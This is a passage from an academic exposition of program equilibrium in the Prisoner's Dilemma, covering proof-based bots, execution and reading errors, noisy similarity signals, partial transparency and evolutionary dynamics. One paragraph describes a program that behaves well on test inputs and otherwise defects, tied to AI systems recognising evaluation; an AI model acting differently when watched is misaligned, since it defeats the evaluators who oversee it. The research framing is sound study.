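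The result extends to every program that responds only to the other's code, as long as errors affect only the final actions. If a player would earn u on average without errors, then with errors the player earns

(1 − 2d)u + 4d.

For d below 1/2, this preserves the order of all payoffs, including averages over possible submission errors, so the earlier results about which programs survive submission errors still hold under both Selten's test and Myerson's. This exact result depends on the payoffs used here, in which each player's action contributes a separate amount. In other games, execution errors can change which program is best, although a strict equilibrium in a finite library survives if the errors are rare enough.

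However, a program that checks only intentions can be exploited if players can influence their own error rates. Suppose one player runs a program that always returns "cooperate" on a machine with a 10% error rate, while the other runs FairBot on a machine with a 1% error rate. FairBot still cooperates because the first player's code returns "cooperate", and the first player earns 3.07 instead of the 2.98 they would earn with a 1% error rate. An opponent could gain the same 0.09 against a FairBot with a threshold of 0.9. A FairBot that required registered cooperation with probability at least 0.99 would prevent this, so the choice between the two programs depends on whether players can make errors on purpose.

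### Cooperation between different programs

Oesterheld's note, which showed that FairBot and Grounded FairBot cooperate when there are no errors, also covers PrudentBot and CIMCIC, a program from Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. The note shows that any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium if Grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε no higher than 2/3 and PrudentBot is sufficiently tolerant.

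CIMCIC and Grounded FairBot are the easiest pair to analyze because showing that they cooperate doesn't require Löb's theorem. If CIMCIC cooperates, Grounded FairBot does too, and CIMCIC needs to prove this implication in order to cooperate.

PrudentBot cooperates with Grounded FairBot only if θ, the probability with which it requires opponents to defect against DefectBot, is at most 1 − ε. Oesterheld's proposition lists θ = 1 − ε as a case where PrudentBot defects, but the proof and the main theorem correctly treat it as a case where both programs cooperate.

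A small difference in θ can have a large effect. With ε = 0.1, both players get 3 if θ is 0.9. If θ is 0.91, PrudentBot defects while Grounded FairBot cooperates 10% of the time, so PrudentBot earns 1.3 and Grounded FairBot earns 0.9. If execution errors also occur inside simulations, at a rate of 1%, Grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only 88.3% of the time, so a PrudentBot with θ = 0.9 stops cooperating with it.

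Errors in simulations can also keep FairBot from cooperating with Grounded FairBot. Suppose again that ε = 0.1 and d = 1%. Even when FairBot returns "cooperate", Grounded FairBot sometimes copies a simulated mistake, so the machine registers its cooperation only 98.1% of the time. This is below 0.99, the only threshold at which two copies of FairBot cooperate in exact equilibrium, so a FairBot with that threshold does not cooperate with Grounded FairBot. A FairBot that requires certainty about what the other program's code returns does not cooperate either, because a simulated mistake can change the result.

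Lowering FairBot's threshold for registered cooperation to 1 − 2d solves the problem for every ε. At an error rate of 1%, the threshold becomes 0.98, and an opponent can gain at most 0.01 by exploiting it, which seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of cooperating with a different kind of program.

### Searches that end too soon

The discussion so far assumes that FairBot finds every proof it needs. If its search is limited to k characters, it may miss one, which is a different kind of error. As long as the proof system is sound, FairBot can fail to recognise that an opponent cooperates, but it can't mistake a defector for a cooperator. The error is also deterministic, so repeating the search with the same two programs doesn't help, and only a higher limit might.

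This error always makes FairBot defect. If its budget is too small to prove that CooperateBot cooperates, FairBot defects and gets 4, while CooperateBot gets 0. Two FairBots with very small budgets both defect and get 1 each. FairBot cannot be exploited at any budget, but a cooperative opponent gets a lower payoff if its code is too hard to analyse. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because FairBot rewards opponents for making their cooperation easy to verify.

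Two FairBots with large budgets cooperate. This is not obvious, because each must prove that the other will find a proof, which might seem to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked initially gave the right answer with a valid argument.

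Critch's version of Löb's theorem considers a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k, that

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

If f grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For two FairBots, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate when both have budget k, and f(k) is k. A proof within the budget would make them cooperate, so the condition holds.

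Such a proof can fit within the budget because one general argument of fixed length covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k mainly requires writing down that number. A budget of one billion has only ten digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than the budget.

The theorem also requires the proof system to check its own proofs using a reasonable amount of resources. Critch expected this amount to be roughly proportional to a proof's length in practical systems. Duclaux and colleagues prove a much looser bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16. They show that this is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs far shorter than the budget.

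Critch proves that any two programs cooperate, even if their code and budgets differ, as long as both budgets are large enough and each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates. The permitted proof length must grow sufficiently with the length of the opponent's code, so that a long program does not use up the whole search. The theorem establishes that a large enough budget exists but does not specify its size.

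### CupodBot and the benefit of the doubt

Cooperating by default might seem more forgiving if a program can miss true statements. CupodBot, introduced by Critch and colleagues, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Because its proof system is sound, it defects only against programs that defect, and so never exploits anyone. FairBot, by contrast, sometimes defects against programs that cooperate.

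CupodBot's mistakes harm its own player. With a budget of 10 characters, it can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets 0. It finds the proof and defects if the budget is a billion characters, but a budget that large also stops it from cooperating with itself.

When two CupodBots meet, each searches for a proof that the other defects, and defects if it finds one. A proof that both defect would therefore lead both to defect. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, they find such a proof when their budgets are large enough, and so both defect. The same argument shows that two FairBots cooperate, because each FairBot searches for a proof that the other cooperates.

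CupodBot does even worse against FairBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that FairBot would exploit CupodBot. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other. One could try to use this symmetry in a proof, but the proof system might treat the two words differently. Duclaux and colleagues specify a system in which exchanging the words throughout a valid proof always gives another valid proof of the same length.

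Suppose FairBot and CupodBot have equal budgets, of any size. If CupodBot found a proof that FairBot defects, exchanging the two actions would give an equally long proof that CupodBot cooperates. FairBot would find this second proof and cooperate, while CupodBot would defect because of the first. Both proofs would then have false conclusions, which soundness rules out. So neither program finds a proof, and by default FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

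The next table gives the row player's payoffs when all budgets are large.

| | FairBot | CupodBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **CupodBot** | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

FairBot weakly dominates CupodBot both here and in the eight-program library of Duclaux and colleagues, so Selten's test rules CupodBot out in both. Two CupodBots are not even in equilibrium, because either player could switch to FairBot and get 4 instead of 1. CooperateBot also does better against CupodBot than CupodBot does, because CupodBot can't find a proof that CooperateBot defects.

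As before, adding an unusual program can change the result for CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues define one that cooperates with every program except FairBot. Against this program, CupodBot gets 3 and FairBot gets 1, so FairBot no longer weakly dominates CupodBot. CupodBot could then survive Selten's test, but not in an equilibrium with itself.

Leniency therefore does not guarantee robustness. A FairBot that accepts slightly less than certain cooperation can withstand execution errors, although too much tolerance invites exploitation. CupodBot is lenient in that it cooperates when it cannot prove what the opponent will do, so cooperation depends on a lack of information. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal how they work first move from policies like CupodBot's to policies like FairBot's, because greater transparency could otherwise lead both sides to defect.

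DIMCID defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection, and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues show that with a large enough proof-search budget it defects against every program. The statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is automatically true when DIMCID defects. A proof of the statement would make DIMCID defect and so make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID therefore finds such a proof whatever the opponent does.

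### When the outcome depends on an open question

Sometimes a program cooperates only because its own proof search has failed, so an opponent must prove that the search fails to prove that the program cooperates. One could prove the failure by checking every possible proof up to the limit of k characters, but writing out this check might take far more than k characters.

The same budget is not always enough. For example, a program might search for a proof that it will defect against itself, cooperate if it finds one, and defect otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be false. So it finds none and defects, but no proof that it defects fits within its budget.

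In other cases, the answer is unknown. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. When it meets FairBot, it searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, finds none, and cooperates. FairBot can confirm that the program will cooperate only by proving, within its own budget, that a search of the same size failed. Both programs cooperate if that proof fits within the budget; otherwise, FairBot defects and exploits the other program.

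Duclaux and colleagues relate such cases to an open question in logic. For any length n, their proof system can prove that no proof of at most n characters derives a contradiction in it, but nobody knows whether it can do so in roughly n characters. The answer matters for 9 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs they study. In these pairings, a proof within the budget that FairBot's opponent cooperates would also give a short proof of consistency. By default, the paper reports outcomes assuming that the required proofs do not fit within the budget.

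PrudentBot checks for a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The original uses a stronger proof system for this check, so a bounded version that uses one system and budget throughout may not find the proof. Duclaux and colleagues show that bounded PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot if the proof fits within the budget, and defects against both if it does not.

The result of Selten's test can depend on whether bounded PrudentBot can complete its second proof. In the library of CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, the test selected mutual PrudentBot. If bounded PrudentBot can't complete the second proof, it acts exactly like DefectBot in this library. Mutual FairBot then survives every pattern of rare submission errors, while mutual defection survives only some of them. Giving PrudentBot a much larger budget for the second proof than for the first might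 restore the original result, but the programs in the paper's library use the same budget for both.

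## Errors in reading or predicting the other program

Other reading errors can be random and go in either direction, unlike those caused by a proof search that ends too soon. For example, a program may get only a rough description of its opponent.

Suppose a program called SignalBot receives a signal that labels its opponent "own kind" or "stranger", and cooperates only if the label is "own kind". Against another SignalBot, the label is wrongly "stranger" with probability f, so SignalBot defects against its own kind. Against any other program, the label is wrongly "own kind" with probability m, so SignalBot cooperates with what may be a defector. CliqueBot is the case in which f and m are both zero. Economists call such games self-referential. David Levine and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied strategies that recognise their own kind, and Juan Block and Levine studied codes of conduct that players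 observe through noisy signals.

Two SignalBots each cooperate with probability 1 − f, so each player earns

1 + 3(1 − f) − (1 − f) = 1 + 2(1 − f).

A player who switches to DefectBot earns 1 + 3m. The switch doesn't pay if

2(1 − f) ≥ 3m.

When f and m are both 5%, the left side is 1.9 and the right side is 0.15. SignalBot earns 2.9 and DefectBot earns 1.15. This condition and the calculations based on it follow from the payoffs and seem to be unpublished.

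| False alarms f | Missed defectors m | Two SignalBots earn | DefectBot earns | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.9 | 1.15 | yes |
| 5% | 60% | 2.9 | 2.8 | yes |
| 5% | 70% | 2.9 | 3.1 | no |
| 50% | 5% | 2 | 1.15 | yes |
| 90% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.15 | yes |

The equilibrium survives high error rates, including false alarms so frequent that the programs hardly ever cooperate. It also survives submission errors. At f = m = 5%, SignalBot remains the best program to submit even if the opponent submits a wrong program up to 36% of the time, whatever the wrong programs are. For CliqueBot, the limit was 40%.

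The model's weak point is that m is a single number for all other programs. A player who wants to defect will look for the program that the signal is least likely to detect, such as a copy of SignalBot with only the last line changed. If this copy looked exactly like the original, it would pass as "own kind" 95% of the time and earn 3.85. The condition therefore has to hold for the defector that is hardest to detect, so with 5% false alarms, the signal must flag every possible defector at least 37% of the time.

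### Who gains from forgiveness

Ignoring some alarms can lower player 1's payoff, even though some alarms are false. Suppose player 1 changes SignalBot so that it cooperates with probability g after an alarm, and player 2's signal still labels player 1's program "own kind" as often as before. Player 1's probability of cooperating rises by fg, which lowers player 1's payoff by fg and raises player 2's by 3fg. If player 1 ignores every alarm and f is 5%, player 1 loses 0.05 and player 2 gains 0.15.

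Player 1 gets nothing in return for forgiving because player 2's program responds to its own signal, which hasn't changed. Forgiveness would benefit player 1 only if it raised player 2's cooperation rate by more than fg/3, which would require the signal to detect the change in policy and count it in player 1's favor. The change could also count against player 1. If player 2's signal classifies the forgiving version as an unfamiliar program, a player who forgives every alarm earns 0.15 instead of 2.9.

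Things look better if both players adopt the same forgiving version and their signals recognise it as the common kind. Each then earns 2fg more. However, DefectBot also benefits, because the programs now forgive alarms that were correct. To deter it, they need

2(1 − f + fg) ≥ 3[m + (1 − m)g].

With both error rates at 5%, g can be at most 7/11, or about 64%. Without errors the limit is 2/3, the same as for Grounded FairBot. Raising g from 0 (no forgiveness) to 7/11 gives up a lot of deterrence for a small gain, since each player's payoff rises from 2.9 to 2.96 while DefectBot's rises from 1.15 to 2.96.

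The signals must also detect a player who goes back to forgiving less, since doing so saves that player fg. If they can, g can take any value from 0 to 64% in equilibrium, so reading errors allow forgiveness but don't require it.

Misreadings spread between programs that simulate each other, as execution errors do, because each program responds to what the other does. If two Grounded FairBots with ε = 10% misread a simulated cooperation as a defection 5% of the time, each ends up defecting 31% of the time. Two SignalBots with the same rate of false alarms each defect 5% of the time, because one program's false alarm doesn't affect the other.

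But forgiveness is beneficial under simulation for the same reason that errors spread. Against this Grounded FairBot, a program that cooperates more gets back about 2.6 times what it gives up.

### Programs that see how different they are

It is unclear how a signal with only two labels should classify a program that is almost of the same kind. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the labels with a number that measures how much the two programs differ. Its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has one adjustable payoff, and setting it to 3 gives the payoffs used here.

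In their main example, each player submits only a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the measured difference between the two thresholds is no larger than its own threshold. The measured difference is the true difference plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If player 1 submits 0.5 and player 2 submits 0.75, the true difference is 0.25, so player 1's program cooperates if its error is at most 0.25 (25% of the time) and player 2's cooperates if its error is at most 0.5 (50% of the time).

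If both players submit a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate, and this is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 defects a little more by lowering the threshold to 0.9. The programs now differ by 0.1, so player 1's program cooperates 80% of the time and player 2's 90%. Player 1 saves 0.2 by cooperating less but loses 0.3 because player 2 also cooperates less, so player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

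Raising the threshold is worse. At 1.1, player 1's program still always cooperates, but player 2's detects a difference and cooperates only 90% of the time. Player 1 gets 2.7 and player 2 gets 3.1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, in this model, a player never gains by submitting a higher threshold than the opponent's. The more lenient player doesn't even cooperate more, because raising the threshold also makes the programs less alike, and the two effects cancel. Here the signal does respond to forgiveness, but forgiveness counts as a difference between the programs, so the opponent cooperates less.

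Full cooperation is only one of many equilibria. Any threshold between 0 and 1 is a strict equilibrium if both programs use it. A threshold of 0.95 amounts to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and at 0.1 the programs defect 90% of the time. Thresholds of 0 or less give mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

These equilibria are robust to submission errors, although strictness alone does not guarantee this in an infinite game. When both players intend a threshold of 1, a player who changes theirs by a small amount t loses at least t against the intended program and gains at most 3t against a mistaken one. The intended threshold therefore remains best as long as the opponent's mistakes have a total probability below 25%.

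The amount of noise makes no difference in this model. If the errors double, players can double their thresholds, and the game is the same as before. This holds only if players can choose thresholds as far apart as they like, so that the differences to be detected can be arbitrarily large.

The shape of the noise matters more. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no equilibrium is fully cooperative if the errors have no upper limit, as with a normal distribution. To cooperate despite every possible error, a program would have to cooperate at any perceived difference, and then the other player would have no reason to cooperate with it. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that if the payoff is 2 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation and 3 instead of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, the threshold can't lie above the most common error. With normal noise, the programs then cooperate at most half the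 time.

With the payoffs used here, the same condition allows cooperation up to about 96% of the time. Beyond that, a large deviation becomes profitable. When both thresholds are 1.72 standard deviations above the average error, a player can lower theirs to 0.9, which cuts their own cooperation from 96% to 53% but the other program's only from 96% to 82%. The player gains very slightly more from cooperating less than they lose from the other program cooperating less.

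Oesterheld and colleagues prove that other measures of difference can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows. Some of these measures may rate two different programs as more alike than two copies of one program. The paper rules this out by requiring that copies always look most alike, that the measure treat both players equally, and that very large differences give no information about how the other program acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on then gives both players the same payoff. This excludes the unequal outcomes that full access to source code allows, but not mutual defection.

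Players may not find the cooperative equilibria even if they exist. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −5. When the networks took turns improving against each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. A network gains from reacting to similarity only if its opponent already does so. When the networks first practised cooperating with copies of themselves and defecting against random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, with an average payoff of −2.77. Much of the cooperation learned in this first stage disappeared when the networks then trained against each other.

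### Small errors in a continuous description

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) describes each program by numbers that the other program can read. In the simplest case, player 1 picks a number θ₁, player 2 picks a number θ₂, and player 1's program cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂). The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1, and γ measures how strongly a program responds to the other's number.

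The paper assumes that each program reads the other's number exactly and leaves noisy transparency to future work, so it proves nothing about errors in these numbers. But its formula does limit the effect of a small error. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so misreading the other's number by 0.1 changes the probability of cooperation by at most 0.025γ. With γ = 1.5, that is less than four percentage points, whereas CliqueBot defects if it misreads a single character.

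Todorov and colleagues also calculate how large γ must be for selfish players to start moving towards cooperation. Suppose both players have chosen the same number and player 1 raises theirs slightly. If player 1's probability of cooperating rises by s, player 2's rises by γs. With the payoffs used here, player 1's payoff then changes by (3γ − 1)s, so the critical value of γ is 1/3. Grounded FairBot must respond equally strongly before cooperating with it is the better choice.

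Random reading errors don't change this value if both programs make the same kind of error. The errors flatten both programs' responses equally, so the ratio between them is still γ.

When γ is above 1/3, players gain from small steps towards cooperation, but this doesn't guarantee that full cooperation is an equilibrium. Suppose γ is 0.7, players may choose any number from −5 to 5, and both choose 5. Each earns almost exactly 3. If one player switches to −5, that player's program cooperates only 18% of the time while the other still cooperates 82% of the time, and the player who switched earns 3.27. Todorov and colleagues also find that full cooperation isn't an equilibrium at γ = 0.7, with slightly different payoffs, but they find that it is one at γ = 1.5.

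### Programs that receive beliefs

In the model of partial transparency by Duclaux and colleagues, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's source code or a measure of difference. The belief is a list of probabilities for the programs in the library that it might be facing. A "transparency map" determines which belief each program produces in its opponent. The game is an ordinary program game if the map always assigns probability 1 to the correct program. If the map produces the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the belief gives the program no information about which program it is facing.

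A program that acts on a belief about its opponent checks, for each candidate, whether it would cooperate if it were certain of facing that candidate. It adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total is at least α, which the paper calls the caution parameter. For example, suppose a FairBot assigns probability 50% to facing another FairBot, 35% to CooperateBot and 15% to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, so the total is 85%, and it cooperates if α = 0.8 but defects if α = 0.9. If the opponent is DefectBot, the FairBot with α = 0.8 gets 0. A FairBot that acts on beliefs can therefore be exploited, even though its proofs are sound.

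Partial transparency helps only if a program's belief reveals something about what the other program will do. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief it might receive, and any action it might prefer, it can find a substitute program that takes that action on that belief and gives the opponent exactly the same belief as the original.

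They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibria in which each player submits a single program produce exactly the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game in which each player picks a single action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. If both programs cooperated in an equilibrium, either player could switch to an indistinguishable program that defects. The other program would receive the same belief and still cooperate, so the player who switched would gain 1. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because two programs that always defect are an equilibrium whatever they learn about each other.

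SignalBots can cooperate without full transparency, provided that the best-disguised defector passes as "own kind" at most two thirds as often as a real SignalBot does. An undetectable defector passes exactly as often as a real SignalBot, so m = 1 − f. The condition for cooperation then becomes 2(1 − f) ≥ 3(1 − f), which holds only if f = 1, when the programs never cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues give testing as an example. If a player learns about the opponent's program only by running it on certain test inputs, the opponent can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. Tests then deter defection only if the program can't tell a test from the real game. The paper connects this to the worry that AI systems may recognise when somebody is evaluating them.

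### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also vary transparency gradually in their eight-program library. They model beliefs that give most weight to programs similar to the one the opponent submitted. In one version, the distance between two programs is the number of opponents in the library against which they act differently. FairBot and DefectBot, for instance, act differently against three of the eight. In another, the distance depends on how many edits would turn one program's code into the other's.

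The paper measures transparency by drawing one program at random from the belief and calculating how much uncertainty about the true opponent this draw removes on average. The level ranges from 0, where the draw removes no uncertainty, to 1, where it identifies the opponent. The authors tested levels in steps of 0.01, and the table gives the lowest one at which they found a fully cooperative equilibrium.

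| Caution α | Beliefs based on behavior | Beliefs based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With caution 0.8 and beliefs based on behavior, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears. The remaining uncertainty at 0.48 is about the same as if the opponent were one of three equally likely programs. Once full cooperation becomes possible, it remains possible at every higher level of transparency, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

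Caution 1 requires full transparency because, at any lower level, the belief gives every program in the library some probability, including DefectBot. A FairBot that requires certainty therefore never cooperates below full transparency, just as it never cooperated when the machine made execution errors.

The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain the defection at lower levels, because it requires at least two programs to produce each belief, one that cooperates and one that defects. In this library, no two programs act alike against all eight opponents, so when beliefs are based on behavior, each program produces a different belief at any transparency above zero. An opponent that used the whole list of probabilities could work out exactly which program it faced. Much of the apparent lack of information arises because the programs in the experiment only add up some of the probabilities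 and compare the total with α, so two quite different beliefs lead to the same action if both totals fall on the same side.

The jump from 0.47 to 0.48 probably also comes from this rule, since a small change in belief has no effect until some total crosses the threshold. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number, because it changes to 0.57 when beliefs depend on code and could change again with a library other than these eight programs.

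The thresholds also depend on certain proofs about failed searches not fitting within a program's budget, and whether they fit is the open question described earlier. Duclaux and colleagues find that if the proofs do fit, cooperation at high caution levels can appear at low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return as it rises further.

Finally, their model has no random false alarms. A given opponent always produces the same belief, so two programs that cooperate once will cooperate every time they meet. Adding random errors like SignalBot's could make the thresholds less sharp, but nobody seems to have tried it.

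### Signals that have nothing to do with the decision

A program may also rely on a signal that carries no information. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a score from 0% to 100% for their similarity to their opponent, and had them play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Without this score, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% and not at all above that.

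Kundu and colleagues describe this behavior with an equilibrium in which a player who considers switching expects a similar opponent to make the same switch with probability b. With the payoffs used here, a player who switches from cooperation to defection expects a payoff of 4 − 3b, so mutual cooperation is stable if b is at least 1/3. With the paper's own payoffs, the threshold is 1/2.

This reasoning differs from that of a player who submits a program, because submitting a different program changes the signal the opponent receives. A language model that has already received its score can't change that score by defecting. The authors accept that a player who considers only the effects of their own choice would defect at any score.

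The score's source also had little effect on the models' choices. In one test, Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as noise, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated much as they did with meaningful scores.

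Models also gave generous scores when they judged similarity themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, different models gave quite different answers, and scores based on how often they agreed led to almost constant defection. When each model instead estimated similarity from the other's answers and explanations, the scores were high, and the players recovered about 62% of the best achievable welfare.

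A score from coin tosses does not depend on whether the opponent cooperates or defects, so a program that relies on it cannot detect any deviation. A program that cooperates because of such a score gives its opponent no reason to cooperate in return.

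## Populations of programs with recurring mistakes

So far, the choice between FairBot and PrudentBot has depended on how often players submit each wrong program, which the theory did not determine. In a population where people copy programs that do well, selection partly determines these frequencies, because some mistakes die out faster than others.

Suppose many players meet in random pairs, and each program's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. Biologists call this rule replicator dynamics. Mistakes add wrong programs at a low, steady rate. The calculations in the next three subsections follow from these assumptions. They seem to be unpublished for programs, although similar cycles are well known for tit for tat in repeated games.

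### CooperateBots drift in, and DefectBots follow

In a population of FairBots, a CooperateBot earns 3, the same as a FairBot, so the share of CooperateBots can drift up or down by chance. When CooperateBots have share z, a rare DefectBot earns 3z − 2 more than a FairBot, so DefectBots can invade once z exceeds 2/3. Once DefectBots make up a share w, a FairBot earns w more than a CooperateBot.

An invasion of DefectBots ends by itself, because DefectBots wipe out the CooperateBots they live on. Let a be the number of CooperateBots per FairBot and b the number of DefectBots per FairBot. From the payoffs, b changes with a at the rate 2/a − 1, so the quantity

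b + a − 2 ln a

stays constant throughout. This gives the size of each invasion and the population it leaves behind, starting from a tiny number of DefectBots and no further mistakes.

| CooperateBots at the start | DefectBots at their peak | CooperateBots at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.8% | 63% |
| 80% | 18% | 45% |
| 90% | 65% | 9.5% |

FairBots make up the rest in each case, and they end up more numerous than before.

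With a steady trickle of mistakes, the population settles down instead. Let c and d be the rates at which players submit CooperateBot and DefectBot by mistake. CooperateBots lose ground to FairBots at rate w, so arrivals balance losses when zw = c. DefectBots lose ground at rate 2 − 3z, so their balance requires (2 − 3z)w = d. Dividing one equation by the other gives

z = 2c / (d + 3c).

The share of CooperateBots in the population depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. If both mistakes are equally common, the share is 50%, however rare the mistakes are. If DefectBot mistakes are ten times as common as the other kind, it is 15%, and if they are a tenth as common, it is 65%.

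Selten's test excluded CooperateBot completely in this three-program library. In the population, however, FairBot's advantage, which comes from mistakes, shrinks as they become rarer, and selection becomes too weak to remove the CooperateBots that keep arriving.

### What PrudentBots live on

The presence of CooperateBots also favors PrudentBots, which exploit them, but GuardBots punish that exploitation. If GuardBots have share v, FairBot does better than PrudentBot when 2v > z, as in the earlier comparison of mistakes.

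PrudentBots also lose their advantage as they spread. In each meeting with a PrudentBot, a CooperateBot earns 3 less than a FairBot would, and a GuardBot earns 2 less. CooperateBots therefore disappear faster, and z falls relative to v. If no new mistakes occur, a few PrudentBots can begin to spread when z is above 2v, but they survive in the long run only if z starts above 3v. In a population of 58% FairBots, 30% CooperateBots and 12% GuardBots, PrudentBots die out without ever reaching 1%. If the shares are instead 50%, 40% and 10%, PrudentBots end up as about 6% of the population, and FairBots make up the rest.

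Recurring mistakes can sustain PrudentBots for longer. Suppose nearly everyone submits PrudentBot, but players mistakenly submit CooperateBot at rate c and GuardBot at rate g. CooperateBots earn 0 while the average payoff is 3, so their share of the population settles at c/3. GuardBots earn 1, so their share settles at g/2. FairBot beats PrudentBot if g exceeds c/3.

Selection therefore has a weaker version of the effect that Myerson's rule assumes. Mistakes that lose more payoff survive for less time and so become rarer, but only in proportion to the loss. Myerson's rule makes the worse mistake infinitely rarer, which favors FairBot whatever the error rates. Selection still favors PrudentBot if the population produces more than three CooperateBots for every GuardBot.

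The outcome also depends on which program is already common. In a population of FairBots, a GuardBot loses nothing unless PrudentBots are present. GuardBots can therefore accumulate, and the more there are, the harder it is for PrudentBot to enter.

### How long a population stays in each state

In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, based a refinement on recurring mistakes. They considered populations in which players usually respond sensibly to what others do but occasionally choose at random. Such a population never settles permanently in one state, because enough simultaneous mistakes can always move it to another. Over a long period, it spends a definite fraction of its time in each state. A state is stochastically stable if this fraction stays above zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

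One usually finds the stochastically stable states by counting mistakes. For each state where the population can settle, one finds the smallest total number of mistakes needed to reach it from the others, and the states with the lowest total are stochastically stable. If a game has two equilibria, and leaving the first takes fifty mistakes while leaving the second takes two, the first is stochastically stable.

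This count does not separate the programs considered here. Suppose players copy successful programs and new programs arrive only by mistake. One mistake puts a CooperateBot into a population of FairBots, and because the two earn the same, it can spread to everyone by chance. A second mistake introduces a DefectBot, which takes over. A third introduces a FairBot, which earns the same as the DefectBots until chance produces a second FairBot, and then both earn more than the DefectBots. Each step in this cycle takes one mistake, so all three states are stochastically stable.

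We therefore compute next how likely each mistake is to spread. At each step in a population of 100 players, one player's program is copied, with probability proportional to e raised to its average payoff, and replaces the program of another player chosen at random. A lone CooperateBot takes over a population of FairBots 1% of the time, a lone DefectBot takes over CooperateBots 64% of the time, and a lone FairBot takes over DefectBots 10% of the time. If every wrong program is equally likely and each mistake takes over or disappears before the next one occurs, the population divides its time as follows.

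| Programs available | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | GuardBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1% | 9% | 90% | | |
| Four | 0.3% | 0.9% | 36% | 63% | |
| Five | 0.3% | 0.7% | 27% | 55% | 17% |

Cooperation prevails in all three cases. With three programs and 1,000 players, FairBot's share of the time rises to 97%. But PrudentBot stays ahead of FairBot even when GuardBot is available, contrary to Myerson's test. This is because mistakes arrive one at a time, and FairBot has an advantage over PrudentBot only when several kinds are present together. A lone GuardBot among PrudentBots dies out before it can give FairBot that advantage, so GuardBots protect only a population that already consists of them.

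Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, applied the methods of Kandori and colleagues and of Young to players who can tell, before acting, how an opponent will behave. They showed that a strategy is the only long-run outcome if it beats every other strategy in pairwise contests. No program in the table does this, because FairBot ties with both CooperateBot and PrudentBot. According to the abstract of the published version, long-run outcomes are efficient when players recognize opponents perfectly, and become less efficient as their information gets worse.

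### A few players who never adapt

Mistakes in a population can come from players who commit to a fixed strategy because they are stubborn, confused or have unusual preferences. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) treats these committed players as trembles. Players in its model cannot read source code. Each meets a new partner in every round of a Prisoner's Dilemma and sees a random sample of k actions that the partner took against earlier opponents. A small share of players is committed, and at least one of their strategies randomizes after every possible sample, so that every record can occur. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria as the committed share goes to zero.

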